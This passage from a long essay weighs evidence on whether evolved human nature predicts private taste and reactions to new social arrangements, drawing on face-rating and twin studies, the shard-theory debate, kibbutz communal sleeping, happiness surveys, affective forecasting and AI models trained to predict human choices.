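Culture does not explain most private taste, at least in faces. *Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others* analyses more than 2.5 million ratings of traits that people saw in faces. The judges' country or region explained at most 5 per cent of the variance in any trait, and differences between individual judges explained much more. The sample covered Africa and Asia poorly. Culture seems to matter more for some other preferences. Lee, Van Geert and colleagues, in *Visual and Auditory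 Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures*, asked 4,835 people in ten countries to rate simple shapes, lines, colours and pairs of notes. Average ratings of rectangles were similar across countries, with an average correlation of 0.84, and people generally liked squares best. Ratings of melodies were the least similar. Because these comparisons use national averages, they do not show how much people within a country differ.

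Two people may both prefer smooth skin and a wide smile but give them different weight, or one may like what the other dislikes. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, looked for both patterns in ten public collections of ratings from about 20,000 people. For faces, differences in weight explained almost all of the individual taste that the study's model could predict. In one group of 2,501 people, only 1.6 per cent had preferences broadly opposite to the average. In one collection of artwork ratings, however, 28 per cent of raters went against the majority in their preference between abstract and figurative pictures, so the average would predict the wrong preference for them. A different group judging the same works had far fewer dissenters, so the 28 per cent figure does not apply generally.

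### What a perfect theory of shared taste could predict

Imagine that a theorist worked out shared taste exactly, so that the theory gave every face its true average rating. The theory would still contain nothing about private taste. If s is the shared part of the stable variance and p the private part, the correlation between the theory and the average rating of n people is

correlation = √(s / (s + p/n))

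If half the variance is private, the correlation for one person (n = 1) is √(0.5/1), or 0.71, so the theory explains half the variation in that person's stable ratings. For the average of 100 people, the correlation is √(0.5/0.505), or 0.995, because averaging removes almost all the private variance as one person's fondness for a face cancels out another's dislike.

| Private share | One person | Average of 10 people | Average of 100 people |
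|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (faces, in Leder's study) | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.997 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 75% (abstract art) | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.985 |

The calculation assumes that private tastes are independent. Those of a hundred jazz club members would cancel out less, because they overlap. The calculation also leaves out noise, which in Hönekopp's first experiment would lower the correlation with one person's single ratings from about 0.71 to 0.63. Real results are close to the lower figure. In Higashi's group of 2,501 people, the average of other people's ratings correlated at 0.59 with one person's, and adding 20 of that person's own ratings raised the correlation only to 0.62.

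People's ratings of the same things can be surprisingly inconsistent. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) built a system that interviewed 30 people about their tastes and learned from their ratings of photographs. It then predicted their ratings of further photographs more accurately than their own later re-ratings did. Other participants, given the same ratings and interviews, made the worst predictions, probably because their own tastes influenced their guesses. Part of an apparent failure to understand someone may therefore be that person's own inconsistency, but finding this out takes a lot of data about them.

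Imperfect models can also predict average ratings better than individual ones. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that a program's predictions correlated at 0.56 to 0.67 with the average ratings of five people, but that the program could not usefully predict what individuals would like. The paper suggests that predicting individual tastes would take vastly more data on each person.

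Predictions about a large group can be much better than predictions about individuals, but only if the theory gets shared taste right. Mistakes about shared taste do not average out across people the way mistakes about private taste do. Suppose the theorist's account correlates at only 0.8 with the true shared taste. Its correlation with one person's taste falls to 0.57, and its correlation with the average of 100 people falls to 0.80. Averaging over a million people would barely raise it. For example, if nearly everyone wants contact with people who would help them, a theorist who thinks they only want to see familiar faces will be wrong about the whole country.

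Even a perfectly accurate average may not answer someone's question. A town council choosing a sculpture could learn that the average resident would prefer a bronze horse to a steel cube, but to find out how many people would hate the horse, it would need to know how tastes are distributed.

### Attraction between two people

Choosing a partner matters more than rating a photograph, and evolutionary psychologists have studied it extensively. In *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017) used machine learning to try to predict attraction. About 350 students filled in more than 100 questionnaire measures of their traits and what they wanted in a partner. They then went to speed-dating events, where each spent four minutes with every person of the opposite sex.

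The researchers divided attraction into three parts, much as Hönekopp divided ratings of faces: how much a person liked others in general, how popular a person was, and one person's particular liking for another, beyond what the first two explain. The program predicted 4 to 18 per cent of the variation in how much people liked others and 7 to 27 per cent of the variation in how popular they were, but none of the variation in particular liking. So with a good questionnaire we might guess that Tom will be popular, but not that Anna will have a particular liking for him.

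This result is striking because dating agencies claim to predict compatibility. However, the program had only people's descriptions of themselves. Photographs, recordings of how they talked or information about their former partners might have helped. Four minutes is also a short time, and the attraction that matters for a marriage may develop more slowly.

Eastwick and colleagues (2025), in *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, tested whether 10,358 people in 43 countries liked a partner better when that partner had the qualities they said they wanted. Across 35 qualities they did, but the effect was modest, at 0.19 on a scale where 1 would mean that the match predicted liking perfectly. Part of the effect came from shared taste. Nearly everybody wants a kind, intelligent partner, so such a partner will match almost anyone's ideal. When the researchers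 allowed for this, the effect of a person's own distinctive ideals was 0.11. When they took each quality separately, testing for example whether an ambitious partner pleased people more if they said they valued ambition, the effect averaged only 0.04.

People therefore know something about what attracts them, but not much. This is a problem both for the sceptics' advice to ask people what they want and for evolutionary psychologists who build theories on what people say about their ideal partners. People may still have stable private tastes in partners that they cannot describe, just as someone may recognise a favourite singer without being able to say what is special about the voice.

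### Tastes that people learn

Food provides some of the best evidence that experience can create individual tastes. In a 2001 study, Julie Mennella and her colleagues randomly assigned pregnant women to drink either carrot juice or water in late pregnancy and while breastfeeding. Flavours reach a baby through amniotic fluid and breast milk. When the babies first ate cereal, those exposed to carrot flavour by either route made fewer unhappy faces at carrot-flavoured cereal than at plain cereal. Because the women were assigned to groups at random, genetic differences are unlikely to explain this result.

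Chilli is a more extreme case, since it causes a burning pain that babies and most animals avoid. The psychologist Paul Rozin studied a village in Mexico where children gradually came to like it as they saw older people eat and enjoy it. The village's dogs and pigs ate chilli in scraps every day, but almost none came to prefer it. Exposure alone was evidently not enough, and something about human company, or about how people interpret a harmless pain, made the taste pleasant. Someone who knew only that pain is a primary punishment would have expected people to keep avoiding chilli.

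Animals can also learn sexual preferences. Tod Kippin, James Pfaus and their colleagues let male rats mate with females that smelled of almond, a scent that had no special meaning for rats before the experiment. When these males could later choose between scented and unscented females, they tended to ejaculate first with the scented ones. Falih Köksal, Michael Domjan and their colleagues repeatedly showed male quail a towelling object just before giving them access to a female. About half the males began trying to mate with the object itself, and they kept doing so long after the females stopped coming.

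The quail had much the same training, yet only some developed this attachment. Differences between the birds must have affected what they learned, so a record of their rewards would not have been enough to predict it. How far any of this applies to people is harder to tell, because researchers cannot raise people with controlled sexual experiences, and laboratory attempts to condition sexual arousal have generally produced small effects.

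Behaviour analysts use reinforcement to teach skills, so they need to know what each person finds rewarding. Some work with children who have severe disabilities and cannot explain what they like. In a method that Wayne Fisher and his colleagues described in 1992, the analyst offers a child two things at a time, such as a toy and a biscuit, and notes which one the child reaches for. With 16 items there are 120 pairs, and the analyst uses the choices to rank the items. The analyst then tests the favourite, which counts as a reinforcer for that child if the child presses a switch more often when a press brings the item than when it doesn't.

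Trials are necessary because even people who know the child well can be wrong. Carolyn Green and her colleagues reported in 1988 that staff opinions about what students with profound disabilities liked did not match what the students chose. The students' choices usually worked as rewards, but items picked only by staff usually did not. Analysts also have to repeat the test, because a child may tire of a favourite item. They can do all this without an evolutionary theory, though one would help them choose what to test, such as food, music or an adult's attention.

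### What twins reveal about the causes

To find out whether private tastes come from genes or experience, researchers compare identical twins, who have nearly the same genes, with non-identical twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike, genes probably contribute. A rough estimate is

heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between non-identical twins)

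*Heritability* is the proportion of the variation between people that is associated with genetic differences. If a trait correlates at 0.45 in identical twins and 0.30 in non-identical twins, its heritability is about 0.30. The shared home would account for the other 0.15 of the identical twins' correlation. The remaining 0.55 of the variation comes from experiences the twins do not share, chance events in development and measurement error.

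*Individual aesthetic preferences for faces are shaped mostly by environments, not genes* (Germine, Russell and colleagues, 2015) applied this method to private taste. The researchers first tested more than 35,000 volunteers online, according to Wellesley College's *New Study Shows Opinions About Beauty Are Shaped By Past Experiences* (2015). Medical News Today reports that two people chosen at random agreed on average about 48 per cent, after adjusting for inconsistency in each person's own ratings. This is close to Hönekopp's result, but comes from a far larger sample. The researchers then had 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of non-identical twins rate 200 faces. Genes accounted for only about 22 per cent of the variation in individual preferences, and most of the rest came from influences that twins in the same family did not share.

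A common upbringing evidently does not give two people the same taste in faces. Germine thinks the important experiences are subtle and individual. She told The World's *The science is in* (2015) that a face can become more attractive when someone associates it with a positive emotion. A girl might like a certain kind of smile because her favourite teacher had one, while her twin, who was in another class, might not. This fits shard theory, which traces a person's values to their own history of reward. But the researchers did not record the twins' experiences, so Germine's explanation remains a guess. Influences that twins don't share can also include illness or accidents of brain growth that have nothing to do with reward.

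Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, reanalysed Germine's data, including the twins' ratings of scenes and abstract images as well as faces. The ratings of two unrelated people correlated at 0.54 on average across the three kinds of picture, compared with 0.60 for non-identical twins and 0.64 for identical twins. Genes made some difference, but a stranger's ratings predicted a person's ratings nearly as well as a twin's did. The researchers also measured how typical each person's taste was and how generous their ratings were overall. These measures had heritabilities of 26 to 41 per cent, except that the researchers found no genetic influence on how typical people's taste in abstract images was.

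Twin studies of other preferences, including the sweetness study described earlier, have found a similar range of results. *Heritability of preferences for multiple cues of mate quality in humans* analysed how more than 4,000 twins ranked 13 traits in a partner. Among women, the importance placed on good looks was the most heritable, at 29 per cent. Genes affect some preferences in infancy. *Infants' looking preferences for social versus non-social objects reflect genetic variation* measured how much 536 five-month-old twins preferred looking at faces rather than objects, and found that this preference was 46 per cent heritable.

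### Miller's case against shard theory

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks findings like these count against shard theory. He takes the theory to mean that everyone inherits much the same few crude rewards, and that upbringing and culture account for nearly all the differences in values. If that were right, values should not be very heritable. Yet behaviour geneticists have found moderate heritability for personality, at about 40 per cent, and for political, religious and moral attitudes. One analysis of research on more than 14 million pairs of twins covered 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 49 per cent. Growing up in the same home usually mattered much less.

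Miller also points out that heritability often increases with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. He argues that shard theory implies it should fall, because genes would set up the rewards before birth and experience would shape people from then on. Genes also influence the structure of the whole brain, including the cortex, whose connections shard theorists describe as largely random at first.

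He goes a little too far in claiming that all reliably measured behavioural traits are heritable, with no replicable exceptions. *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust* (Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma, 2014) bases its conclusion on a study of about a thousand people from families with twins. Another exception may be how typical a person's taste in abstract art is. Still, these studies could have missed small effects, and a few exceptions would barely weaken his general point that genes affect people's values.

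Quintin Pope accepts that point. Before looking at any particular trait, he expects genes to explain roughly half the variation in it, and he expects the same of values. He replies that shard theory is about how genes can influence values. In this theory, genes cannot easily locate a learned concept, but they can change the rewards and how a brain learns from them. Alex Turner gives the example of mathematical ability, which is heritable although evolution is unlikely to have built mathematics into the brain. Genes might improve learning in the brain areas that people later use for mathematics.

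The learning rate, which determines how far each experience shifts an expectation, could change what someone cares about. Suppose Maya and Ella begin with no feelings about dogs, and each is bitten by a dog, an experience worth −10. Maya's genes give her a high learning rate of 0.5 for frightening events, so she now expects −5 from dogs and keeps away from them. Ella's rate is 0.1, so her expectation falls only to −1. She still goes near dogs, and each friendly one is worth 2. After four such meetings her expectation is just above zero, and in time she may come to love dogs. Maya never finds out that most dogs are friendly. If Maya has an identical twin with the same learning rate, the twin will probably react to a bite much as she did. Researchers would then find that love of dogs was heritable, although no gene contained any information about dogs.

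Steven Byrnes explains the increase with age in a similar way. A girl might have built-in rewards that would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but if she has a sheltered childhood, she may never hear any. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, so she has more chances to find ideas that suit her. Her identical twin does too, so the two may grow more alike after leaving home. Byrnes also thinks that genes determine the large-scale wiring of the cortex while experience determines the details. Programmers likewise decide how the layers of an artificial neural network connect before training it.

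These replies show that heritable values are compatible with shard theory, but not that genes work in this way. They could also explain almost any heritability that researchers might find. To make the theory predict anything about heritability, its supporters will have to specify which learning settings matter and how much they vary.

### Why heritability does not measure what is built in

Heritability concerns only differences between people, so both sides can easily read too much into it. Genes build our feet, but the heritability of having two feet is close to zero, because most people who lack a foot lost it through an accident or illness. Likewise, if genes gave everyone an identical desire for company, twin studies would show no heritability for it. These studies therefore cannot detect drives that everyone has to the same degree, which are the ones evolutionary psychologists most want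 to list.

A trait can also be heritable without being built in. Tall people are more likely to play basketball, and height is highly heritable, so playing basketball will be somewhat heritable wherever people play it. Nobody concludes from this that evolution produced a drive to play basketball. Heritability also changes with circumstances. When all children get enough to eat, differences in diet no longer affect height much, so the heritability of height rises even though no genes have changed.

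Twin studies are thus good evidence against the idea that upbringing alone makes people's values differ, but poor evidence about whether the brain contains a built-in concept of a friend, a rival or death. Miller argues separately that evolution has evidently found ways to build quite specific motives, because animals of many species reliably avoid predators, choose mates and look after their young. Genetic differences produce slightly different brains, and selection keeps whichever work best, so genes do not have to find the right neurons in an adult brain.

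A critic replied that Miller's argument explains why a useful motive would spread, but not how it develops in each child, which was Turner's question. Babies can blink at birth, but they have to learn what death is before they can fear it. Miller answered that biologists understand very little about how genes build a hand either, and nobody doubts that they do. He is right that not knowing how genes could build in a motive's content is weak evidence against built-in content, but it is not evidence for it either. The sibling research supports a specific evolved mechanism much better than heritability does, because the researchers predicted how feelings would depend on particular cues.

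Researchers could distinguish these explanations by comparing identical twins raised apart in different surroundings. Suppose one twin in each pair grew up on a farm and the other among musicians. If genes mainly affect learning settings, both twins might form unusually strong attachments, but one to horses and the other to violins. If genes supply more specific content, the twins should more often care about the same things despite their different opportunities. It would be difficult to find enough such pairs, because they are rare and adoption agencies often choose similar homes.

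In a more practical study, researchers could give twin babies several harmless, unfamiliar flavours, randomly choose which one each twin gets with a favourite food, and test the children's liking years later. If the children mostly preferred the flavour paired with the favourite food, their history of reward would be the main cause. If identical twins preferred the same flavours regardless of the pairing, genes would be more important. If identical twins resembled each other mainly in how strongly the pairing affected them, that would be direct evidence for inherited learning settings. Researchers would still have to test children before they had eaten anything, as they have with sugar, to find out what all children have in common from the start.

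## Whether human nature predicts how people take to new social conditions

Averages are easier to predict than individuals, so a theory of evolved drives should do best at predicting how a whole community will take to a new way of living. A prediction counts in the theory's favour only if it is made before the result and is specific enough to turn out wrong. It should also be better than a sensible person's guess without the theory. Such predictions are hard to find, partly because few communities have tried radically new ways of living while researchers watched.

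### Children's houses on the kibbutz

The kibbutz, a kind of Israeli commune, is one of the best-studied exceptions. The first was founded in 1910 and most of the others in the 1930s and 1940s (Abramitzky 2011, *Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality-Incentives Trade-Off*). The founders hoped to create a "new human being" who cared more about the group than about himself. Members shared their income equally, ate in a communal dining hall and had no private property.

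*"Children of the Dream" Revisited* (Aviezer, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994) describes the traditional kibbutz system, in which children lived apart from their parents. They ate, washed and slept in a house with others their own age, looked after by a caregiver called a metapelet, and spent the late afternoon and evening with their parents. The founders wanted to free women to work as men's equals, to end the absolute authority of fathers, and to discourage individualism. They also had a practical reason, since the early settlements had only one brick building, and the children slept there while the adults lived in tents.

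An evolutionary theorist would expect parents to care far more about their own children than about their neighbours', and babies to become attached to the few adults who look after them. The simplest prediction is that communal child-rearing would fail. A more careful theorist might have noticed that mothers in many societies share the daytime care of their children. But Aviezer and colleagues cite a 1971 survey of 183 societies that found none where babies slept away from their parents. From this one could have predicted that parents would accept communal care during the day but resent being separated from their children at night.

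That is roughly what happened. For *The Nature versus Nurture Debate and the Direct Effect of Parental Influence*, Ebenstein, Gould and colleagues (2019) collected the closing dates of children's houses from 264 kibbutzim. Nearly 80 per cent of kibbutz children born in 1975 lived in a children's house, but only 25 per cent of those born in 1985 and almost none born in 1991 did. Daytime care continued, and researchers rated it the best in the country. After the change, most parents, including most of those who had opposed it, were satisfied with having their children at home at night.

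Mothers led the campaign. For *Bringing the Children Home*, Peled interviewed ten mothers from her own kibbutz, where the children moved home in 1991. One recalled her delight when her fourteen-month-old daughter, who had broken a leg, had to stay at home for three months because the night guard could not manage a baby in a cast. Women who had grown up in children's houses tended to accept the system less for their own children than women who had joined the kibbutz as adults, the opposite of what Peled had assumed. One woman who had grown up in a children's house remembered having a lot of fun there, but she was never happy about taking her own children there to sleep.

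This counts against the view that people simply come to value whatever rewarded them when they were young. However, only the women who joined as adults had chosen kibbutz life, and ten interviews are too few to show how common either attitude was. Peled also found mothers who were content throughout. They trusted the caregivers and liked spending time with their children without having to enforce rules.

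Many children liked the system too. At Baram, the last kibbutz to give it up, a father told The Independent that the pressure for change came from the mothers and that the children wanted to stay. The older children had no vote. JTA reports that the 80 children waited more than a year after the decision while the kibbutz enlarged their parents' homes.

Babies seem to have found the nights difficult. Psychologists assess a baby's attachment by briefly separating it from its mother and watching how it behaves when she returns. A securely attached baby shows its distress and lets her comfort it. In *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement*, Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues compared 23 babies who slept in communal houses with 25 who slept at home. Of the babies who slept communally, 48 per cent were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 80 per cent of those who slept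 at home. The two groups were similar in temperament, daytime care and how their mothers played with them. But at night in the communal houses, two women watched over all the children under twelve, partly by intercom, and different women took over each week. A crying baby therefore often got a slow response from someone it hardly knew.

The study is small, and each kibbutz had chosen its own sleeping arrangements, so the communities may have differed in other ways. Aviezer and colleagues conclude that kibbutz children generally grew into well-functioning adults, though several studies found less emotional intensity in their close relationships.

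### Was the end of communal sleeping predicted?

Aviezer and colleagues mention researchers who predicted in the early 1980s that family life would become more important on the kibbutz. By then the movement to bring children home had been growing for about twenty years, so the prediction was a reasonable extrapolation and did not need a theory of human nature. But the end of communal sleeping was not obvious to everyone. Agassi (1989), in *Gender Equality*, still described it as the rule in a major kibbutz federation only a few years before it almost disappeared.

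In 1975 the anthropologists Lionel Tiger and Joseph Shepher gave an evolutionary explanation of the return to family life. They thought that women inherit a "biogrammar" that disposes them towards domestic and maternal activities. They used data on 34,040 members, according to a hostile review of their book (Kirkus Reviews, *Women in the Kibbutz*), but they too were explaining a trend that had already begun. The strongest claim came later, in *Balancing the family and the collective in raising children* (Aviezer, Sagi and Van Ijzendoorn, 2002), which argues that communal sleeping was "predestined to be discontinued" because it betrayed the attachment needs of most parents and children. By 2002 the outcome was already known. The claim is also hard to refute because it doesn't specify when communal sleeping would end, so it is compatible with the system having lasted for several generations.

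Agassi argues instead that the kibbutz never tried equality between the sexes. Women did nearly all the work in the children's houses, kitchens and laundries, which members valued less than farming or industry. Men held most of the interesting and powerful jobs. A woman who spent all day looking after other people's children might well prefer to look after her own, even without an evolved preference for doing so. This is a good argument against Tiger and Shepher, because we cannot tell from the kibbutz what women would choose if men did half the childcare. It explains less well why parents particularly disliked having their children sleep away from home. Fathers also seem to have liked the move to family sleeping. In *The effect of children's sleeping arrangements (Communal vs. Familial) on fatherhood*, a survey of 40 kibbutz fathers, those whose children slept at home were more involved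 with them and more satisfied with being fathers. Only seven preferred communal sleeping, all of them over 50.

One economic explanation is that parents had always wanted their children at home and eventually became rich enough to build the bedrooms. This is compatible with an evolved wish, since it only explains the delay. But it fits the 1960s and 1970s better than the 1980s, when many kibbutzim took on heavy commitments to enlarge their members' homes despite serious financial trouble. Ebenstein and colleagues found no significant relationship between a kibbutz's wealth and when it closed its children's houses. But their wealth figures date from 2001, after all the houses had closed, so they are an imperfect guide to what each kibbutz could afford at the time.

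Another possibility is that educated parents wanted more influence over their children's schooling. Ebenstein and colleagues estimated how growing up in a children's house affected a child's chance of qualifying for higher education. In percentage points, the effect was about

16.2 − 0.58 × (father's years of education) − 0.57 × (mother's years of education)

The children's house raised the child's chance by about 2.4 points if both parents had 12 years of education, but lowered it by about 2.2 points if both had 16 years. Well-educated parents therefore had a selfish reason to close the houses, but kibbutzim with better-educated parents did not close them significantly earlier.

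War best explains the timing in many places. During the Gulf War of 1991, parents feared that a missile might hit a children's house, and 14 per cent of kibbutzim closed theirs that year. Nobody could have predicted this from human nature, except that frightened parents would want their children near them. The arrangement did not return after the war. One mother in Peled's study called the war a "blessing in disguise", though she felt bad about the people who had died.

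Equal pay declined later, and economics explains that better. Abramitzky points out that equal sharing gives the most productive members a reason to leave, attracts people who expect to earn little, and tempts everyone to work less hard. Strong ideology, social pressure and the difficulty of taking any property when leaving held these problems in check for decades. Then the kibbutzim ran into debt in the 1980s, and Israel's high-technology boom raised what skilled members could earn elsewhere. By 2004 only about 15 per cent of kibbutzim still had full equal sharing. The economic account also explains who left and when, which an evolutionary psychologist could not explain just by saying that people are not built to work for strangers. According to Reason, a later study by Abramitzky and co-authors found that the market reforms were popular with members.

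The kibbutz is therefore good evidence that most parents strongly want their young children close at night, even in a community that had good reasons and decades to discourage this wish. It is much weaker evidence about the nature of women, and it does not show that evolutionary theory can predict such things in advance, because the most accurate prediction available came from a survey of where babies sleep.

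### High satisfaction on low incomes

Some writers think that modern life as a whole is mismatched with human nature. They argue that people evolved in small groups of relatives and friends, so people in large, wealthy, anonymous societies should be less content than those who live more as our ancestors did.

*High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,966 members of Indigenous and local communities at 19 sites around the world and found an average life satisfaction of 6.8 out of 10. Big Think reports that most of the sites had money incomes below $1,000 per person a year, while countries rarely score so high unless their output per person exceeds $40,000 a year. *Happy without money*, an earlier study in two countries, found the highest satisfaction where people used money least.

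These results contradict the idea that people need a lot of money to be satisfied. They fit the mismatch theory less well than they seem to, because the theory predicts that people in small-scale societies should be more satisfied than people in rich countries, and on average the two groups were about equally satisfied. Defenders of the theory could reply that wealth makes up for what modern people have lost. But the two groups would be equally satisfied both if wealth added 2 points to satisfaction and mismatch took 2 away, and if neither wealth nor mismatch had any effect, so this comparison can't show which is true.

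The survey did not test a prediction that evolutionary psychologists had made about these 19 places. The communities are modern, and some of their members are probably farmers or herders with mobile phones, so they are not samples of the ancestral past. *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* cites earlier findings of high well-being among the Inuit, the Maasai and the Amish. The Amish are Christian farmers in North America, so what they share with the Inuit is not a forager's way of life. Close ties to family and neighbours are a more plausible common factor. In McGill University's *Survey of people living in small, rural communities around the world*, Galbraith said that the important factors might differ between societies or be the same few everywhere. Barrington-Leigh emphasised how social our species is, and thought that lives quite unlike our present ones might also be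 highly fulfilling.

The rival explanation is that satisfaction scores do not mean the same thing everywhere. People may judge their lives by comparison with their neighbours', or think it rude to complain. *Happy just because* found satisfaction only slightly above neutral in three Indigenous societies, where people who were satisfied often gave no detailed reason. It warns that cultures differ in how they express happiness, and that its own version of the question makes comparison with other studies harder. Surveys of adults also leave out anyone who died in childhood, which matters a good deal when judging which society is better to be born into.

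Even if everyone had used the scale in the same way, the results would show only that people who grew up in these communities can be content there. An accountant who moved there from Leeds might miss her friends, dental care and privacy. To find out how newcomers take to life there, we would need to study people who had moved.

### Family before romance

Evolutionary psychologists have also tried to measure directly what people care about in their social lives. Douglas Kenrick and his colleagues list several *fundamental social motives*: protecting oneself, avoiding disease, making friends, gaining status, finding a mate, keeping a mate and caring for relatives. Each corresponds to a problem that our ancestors faced repeatedly. In 2020 Ahra Ko and colleagues published ratings of these motives from 27 societies. People generally put caring for their family and keeping their partner at or near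 the top, and finding a mate near the bottom. Students, single people and men cared more than others about finding a mate, but even they rated caring for family as more important.

The theory never implied that finding a mate should come first. Human children need years of care, and a person who already has a partner and children may gain little by looking for someone new. Ko and colleagues point out that someone who knew only what the field studies would have guessed that mate-seeking came first, since evolutionary psychologists have published far more about attraction than about family life. The problem is that a high rating for mate-seeking would have been just as easy to explain, because nobody leaves descendants without a mate.

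The pandemic of 2020 made the study more useful, because it changed the social conditions of almost everyone at once. Cari Pick, Ko and colleagues collected a second round of ratings that year, and the two rounds together covered 15,915 people in 42 countries. Concern about disease was much higher than before, concern for one's children was slightly higher, and interest in finding a mate was slightly lower. Family still came first, even ahead of avoiding disease. We would expect most of this if drives respond to circumstances, but we would also expect it from common sense. The second round also surveyed different people, who were about four years older on average, and these differences alone might explain some of the smaller changes.

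The main rival explanation is that people everywhere learn to say that family matters most. We also can't tell from ratings what people will do. The kibbutz founders presumably loved their children, and they built children's houses partly for the children's benefit. One mother who puts family first might refuse a communal nursery because she wants her baby with her, while another might use it so that she can earn more for her baby.

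### What people expect to feel

Psychologists have found that people's predictions about their own feelings, called *affective forecasts*, are often wrong. A planner who skips the theory and asks people how much they would like a new way of living may therefore get wrong answers.

In a 2003 study, Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert asked students in a university's housing lottery to predict how happy they would be a year after moving into each of several houses. The students expected to be much happier in the desirable houses than in the undesirable ones, but a year later the house made hardly any difference to their happiness. In an earlier study by Gilbert and colleagues, young academics expected a decision about a permanent post to affect their happiness for years. Former colleagues who had already had the decision were about equally happy whether or not they had got the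 post. This comparison is weaker because the forecasts and the outcomes came from different people.

Later work has narrowed these findings. In 2012 Linda Levine and colleagues argued that the error came partly from the questions. Participants first predicted how they would feel about an event, or thought they were being asked to, but later reported how they felt in general, when they might be thinking about something else. When both questions were clearly about the event, the forecasts were fairly accurate. Wilson and Gilbert replied that many studies had found the bias even with clear questions. Both sides can accept that people overestimate how much one event will change their overall mood, and are better at predicting how they will feel when they think about that event.

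People do not always get used to things, either. Erik Lindqvist and colleagues studied more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players and found in 2020 that large prizes raised life satisfaction for over a decade, although a famous 1978 study had found that 22 lottery winners were not much happier than their neighbours. Forecasts can also be too gloomy. Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder asked some commuters near Chicago to talk to a stranger on the train and others to sit in solitude. The talkers had the more pleasant journey, although other commuters had predicted the opposite, and a later study on trains around London found the same kind of mistake. Talking to a stranger is a small change in social conditions, but one that people could easily have tried for themselves.

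### Why selection might favour overestimates

Robson and Samuelson offer an evolutionary explanation for some of these mistakes. They distinguish *decision utility*, which guides a choice, from *experienced utility*, the satisfaction that follows it. In their example, people expect to be much happier in California because of the weather, but those who live there are no happier than anyone else.

In their model, someone makes two choices in succession. The first, x₁, affects fitness directly and also changes what the second, x₂, can achieve. Total fitness, z, is

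z = z₁ + z₂

where z₁ is fitness in the first period and z₂ is fitness in the second. As with Robson's slot machines, selection cannot build in the right choices and can only attach satisfaction to the results. Two limits on the brain make this difficult. There is a maximum and a minimum to how good anything can feel, and people cannot reliably tell two options apart when they feel almost equally good. The best arrangement is for satisfaction to rise steeply over the range of results that a person is likely to be choosing between, and to stay fairly flat elsewhere.

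An invented example shows why this leads to mistaken forecasts. Suppose that satisfaction can range from 0 to 1, and that people cannot notice differences smaller than 0.1. A woman is deciding whether to live in a poor valley, where her fitness will be between 0 and 20, or a rich one, where it will be between 80 and 100. Before she moves, her brain scores the possible results as

V₁ = z / 100

A typical result is 10 in the poor valley and 90 in the rich one, so she compares 0.1 with 0.9 and chooses the rich valley. Once she is there, V₁ is no longer much use. Two fields that would bring her to 88 and 92 differ by only 0.04, and she may choose the wrong one. Her brain would do better with

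V₂ = (z − 80) / 20

The same fields now score 0.4 and 0.6, and she can tell which is better. In the poor valley the best scale would be z / 20, so a typical result feels like 0.5 in either place. She expected the move to make a difference of 0.8, but it made none.

If she had known this beforehand, she would have had no reason to prefer the rich valley, and might have stayed in the poor one and left fewer descendants. Robson and Samuelson conclude that selection can favour people who do not foresee how their feelings will adjust. Their model is about why the utility that guides a choice differs from the utility experienced afterwards, but they also raise the question of which we should use to judge a person's welfare. Moving was the right choice for the woman's fitness but made no difference to how she feels. She might have other reasons for being glad she moved, such as having healthier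 children.

The model shows only that selection could produce this sort of error. Robson and Samuelson built it to explain an error psychologists had already found, and the California result has a simpler explanation, that a question about moving there makes people think about the weather. The model also does not explain why the commuters expected too little from talking to strangers. Still, if the model is even partly right, a survey of what people want before a change could be misleading even if they were better informed.

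### Shock, habit and judgement

People may also reject a change at first and later approve of it. In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. Yudkowsky thinks that a much better future would shock us in the same way, because it would be better by standards we have not yet got used to.

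Yudkowsky tried to invent such a future for a story, adding every arguably good idea that offended him. In this world, people keep scientific knowledge secret and surround it with trials and rituals, so that others can have the pleasure of discovery. He had always loved the idea of science as public knowledge, but imagining this world in detail was enough to make him wonder whether getting rid of textbooks would be a good idea.

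This is one writer's experience with a world he designed himself, and he suspects such a world is especially seductive when it fits one person too well. He also warns that an idea is not right just because it shocks people, because most possible changes would make things worse and people would be correct to recoil from them.

A first reaction is therefore a poor test, but a later judgement can also mislead. People can get used to bad conditions as well as good ones, those who hate a place may leave before anyone asks them, and those who stay may defend a choice for which they gave up a lot. The most useful witnesses have lived under both arrangements and could still choose between them. The kibbutz parents who had opposed home sleeping and were later satisfied with it come close to this, but even they judge from a particular position. Peled's mother who had enjoyed the children's house as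 a girl knew the system thoroughly, yet she saw what was wrong with it from a parent's point of view only after she had become a mother.

### Prediction from data alone

Another way to predict how people will react is to train a program on what people have said and done, without any theory of why they evolved to do it. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published one such program, Centaur, which they made by training an existing language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models did in nearly every experiment.

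Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that differed from its training data. One changed the story of a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets, another offered three options instead of two, and a third set logic problems of a kind it had not trained on. Centaur still did well, but these conditions were only modestly new, since participants did not have to change how they lived. Two critics, Wei Liu and Nai Ding, removed the instructions from the tasks and reported that Centaur could still predict people's choices fairly well. It may therefore have relied partly on patterns in the sequence of choices, which would be of little help in predicting how people would take to a commune.

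Other programs imitate particular people. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered a social survey as each person would. They scored it against how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later:

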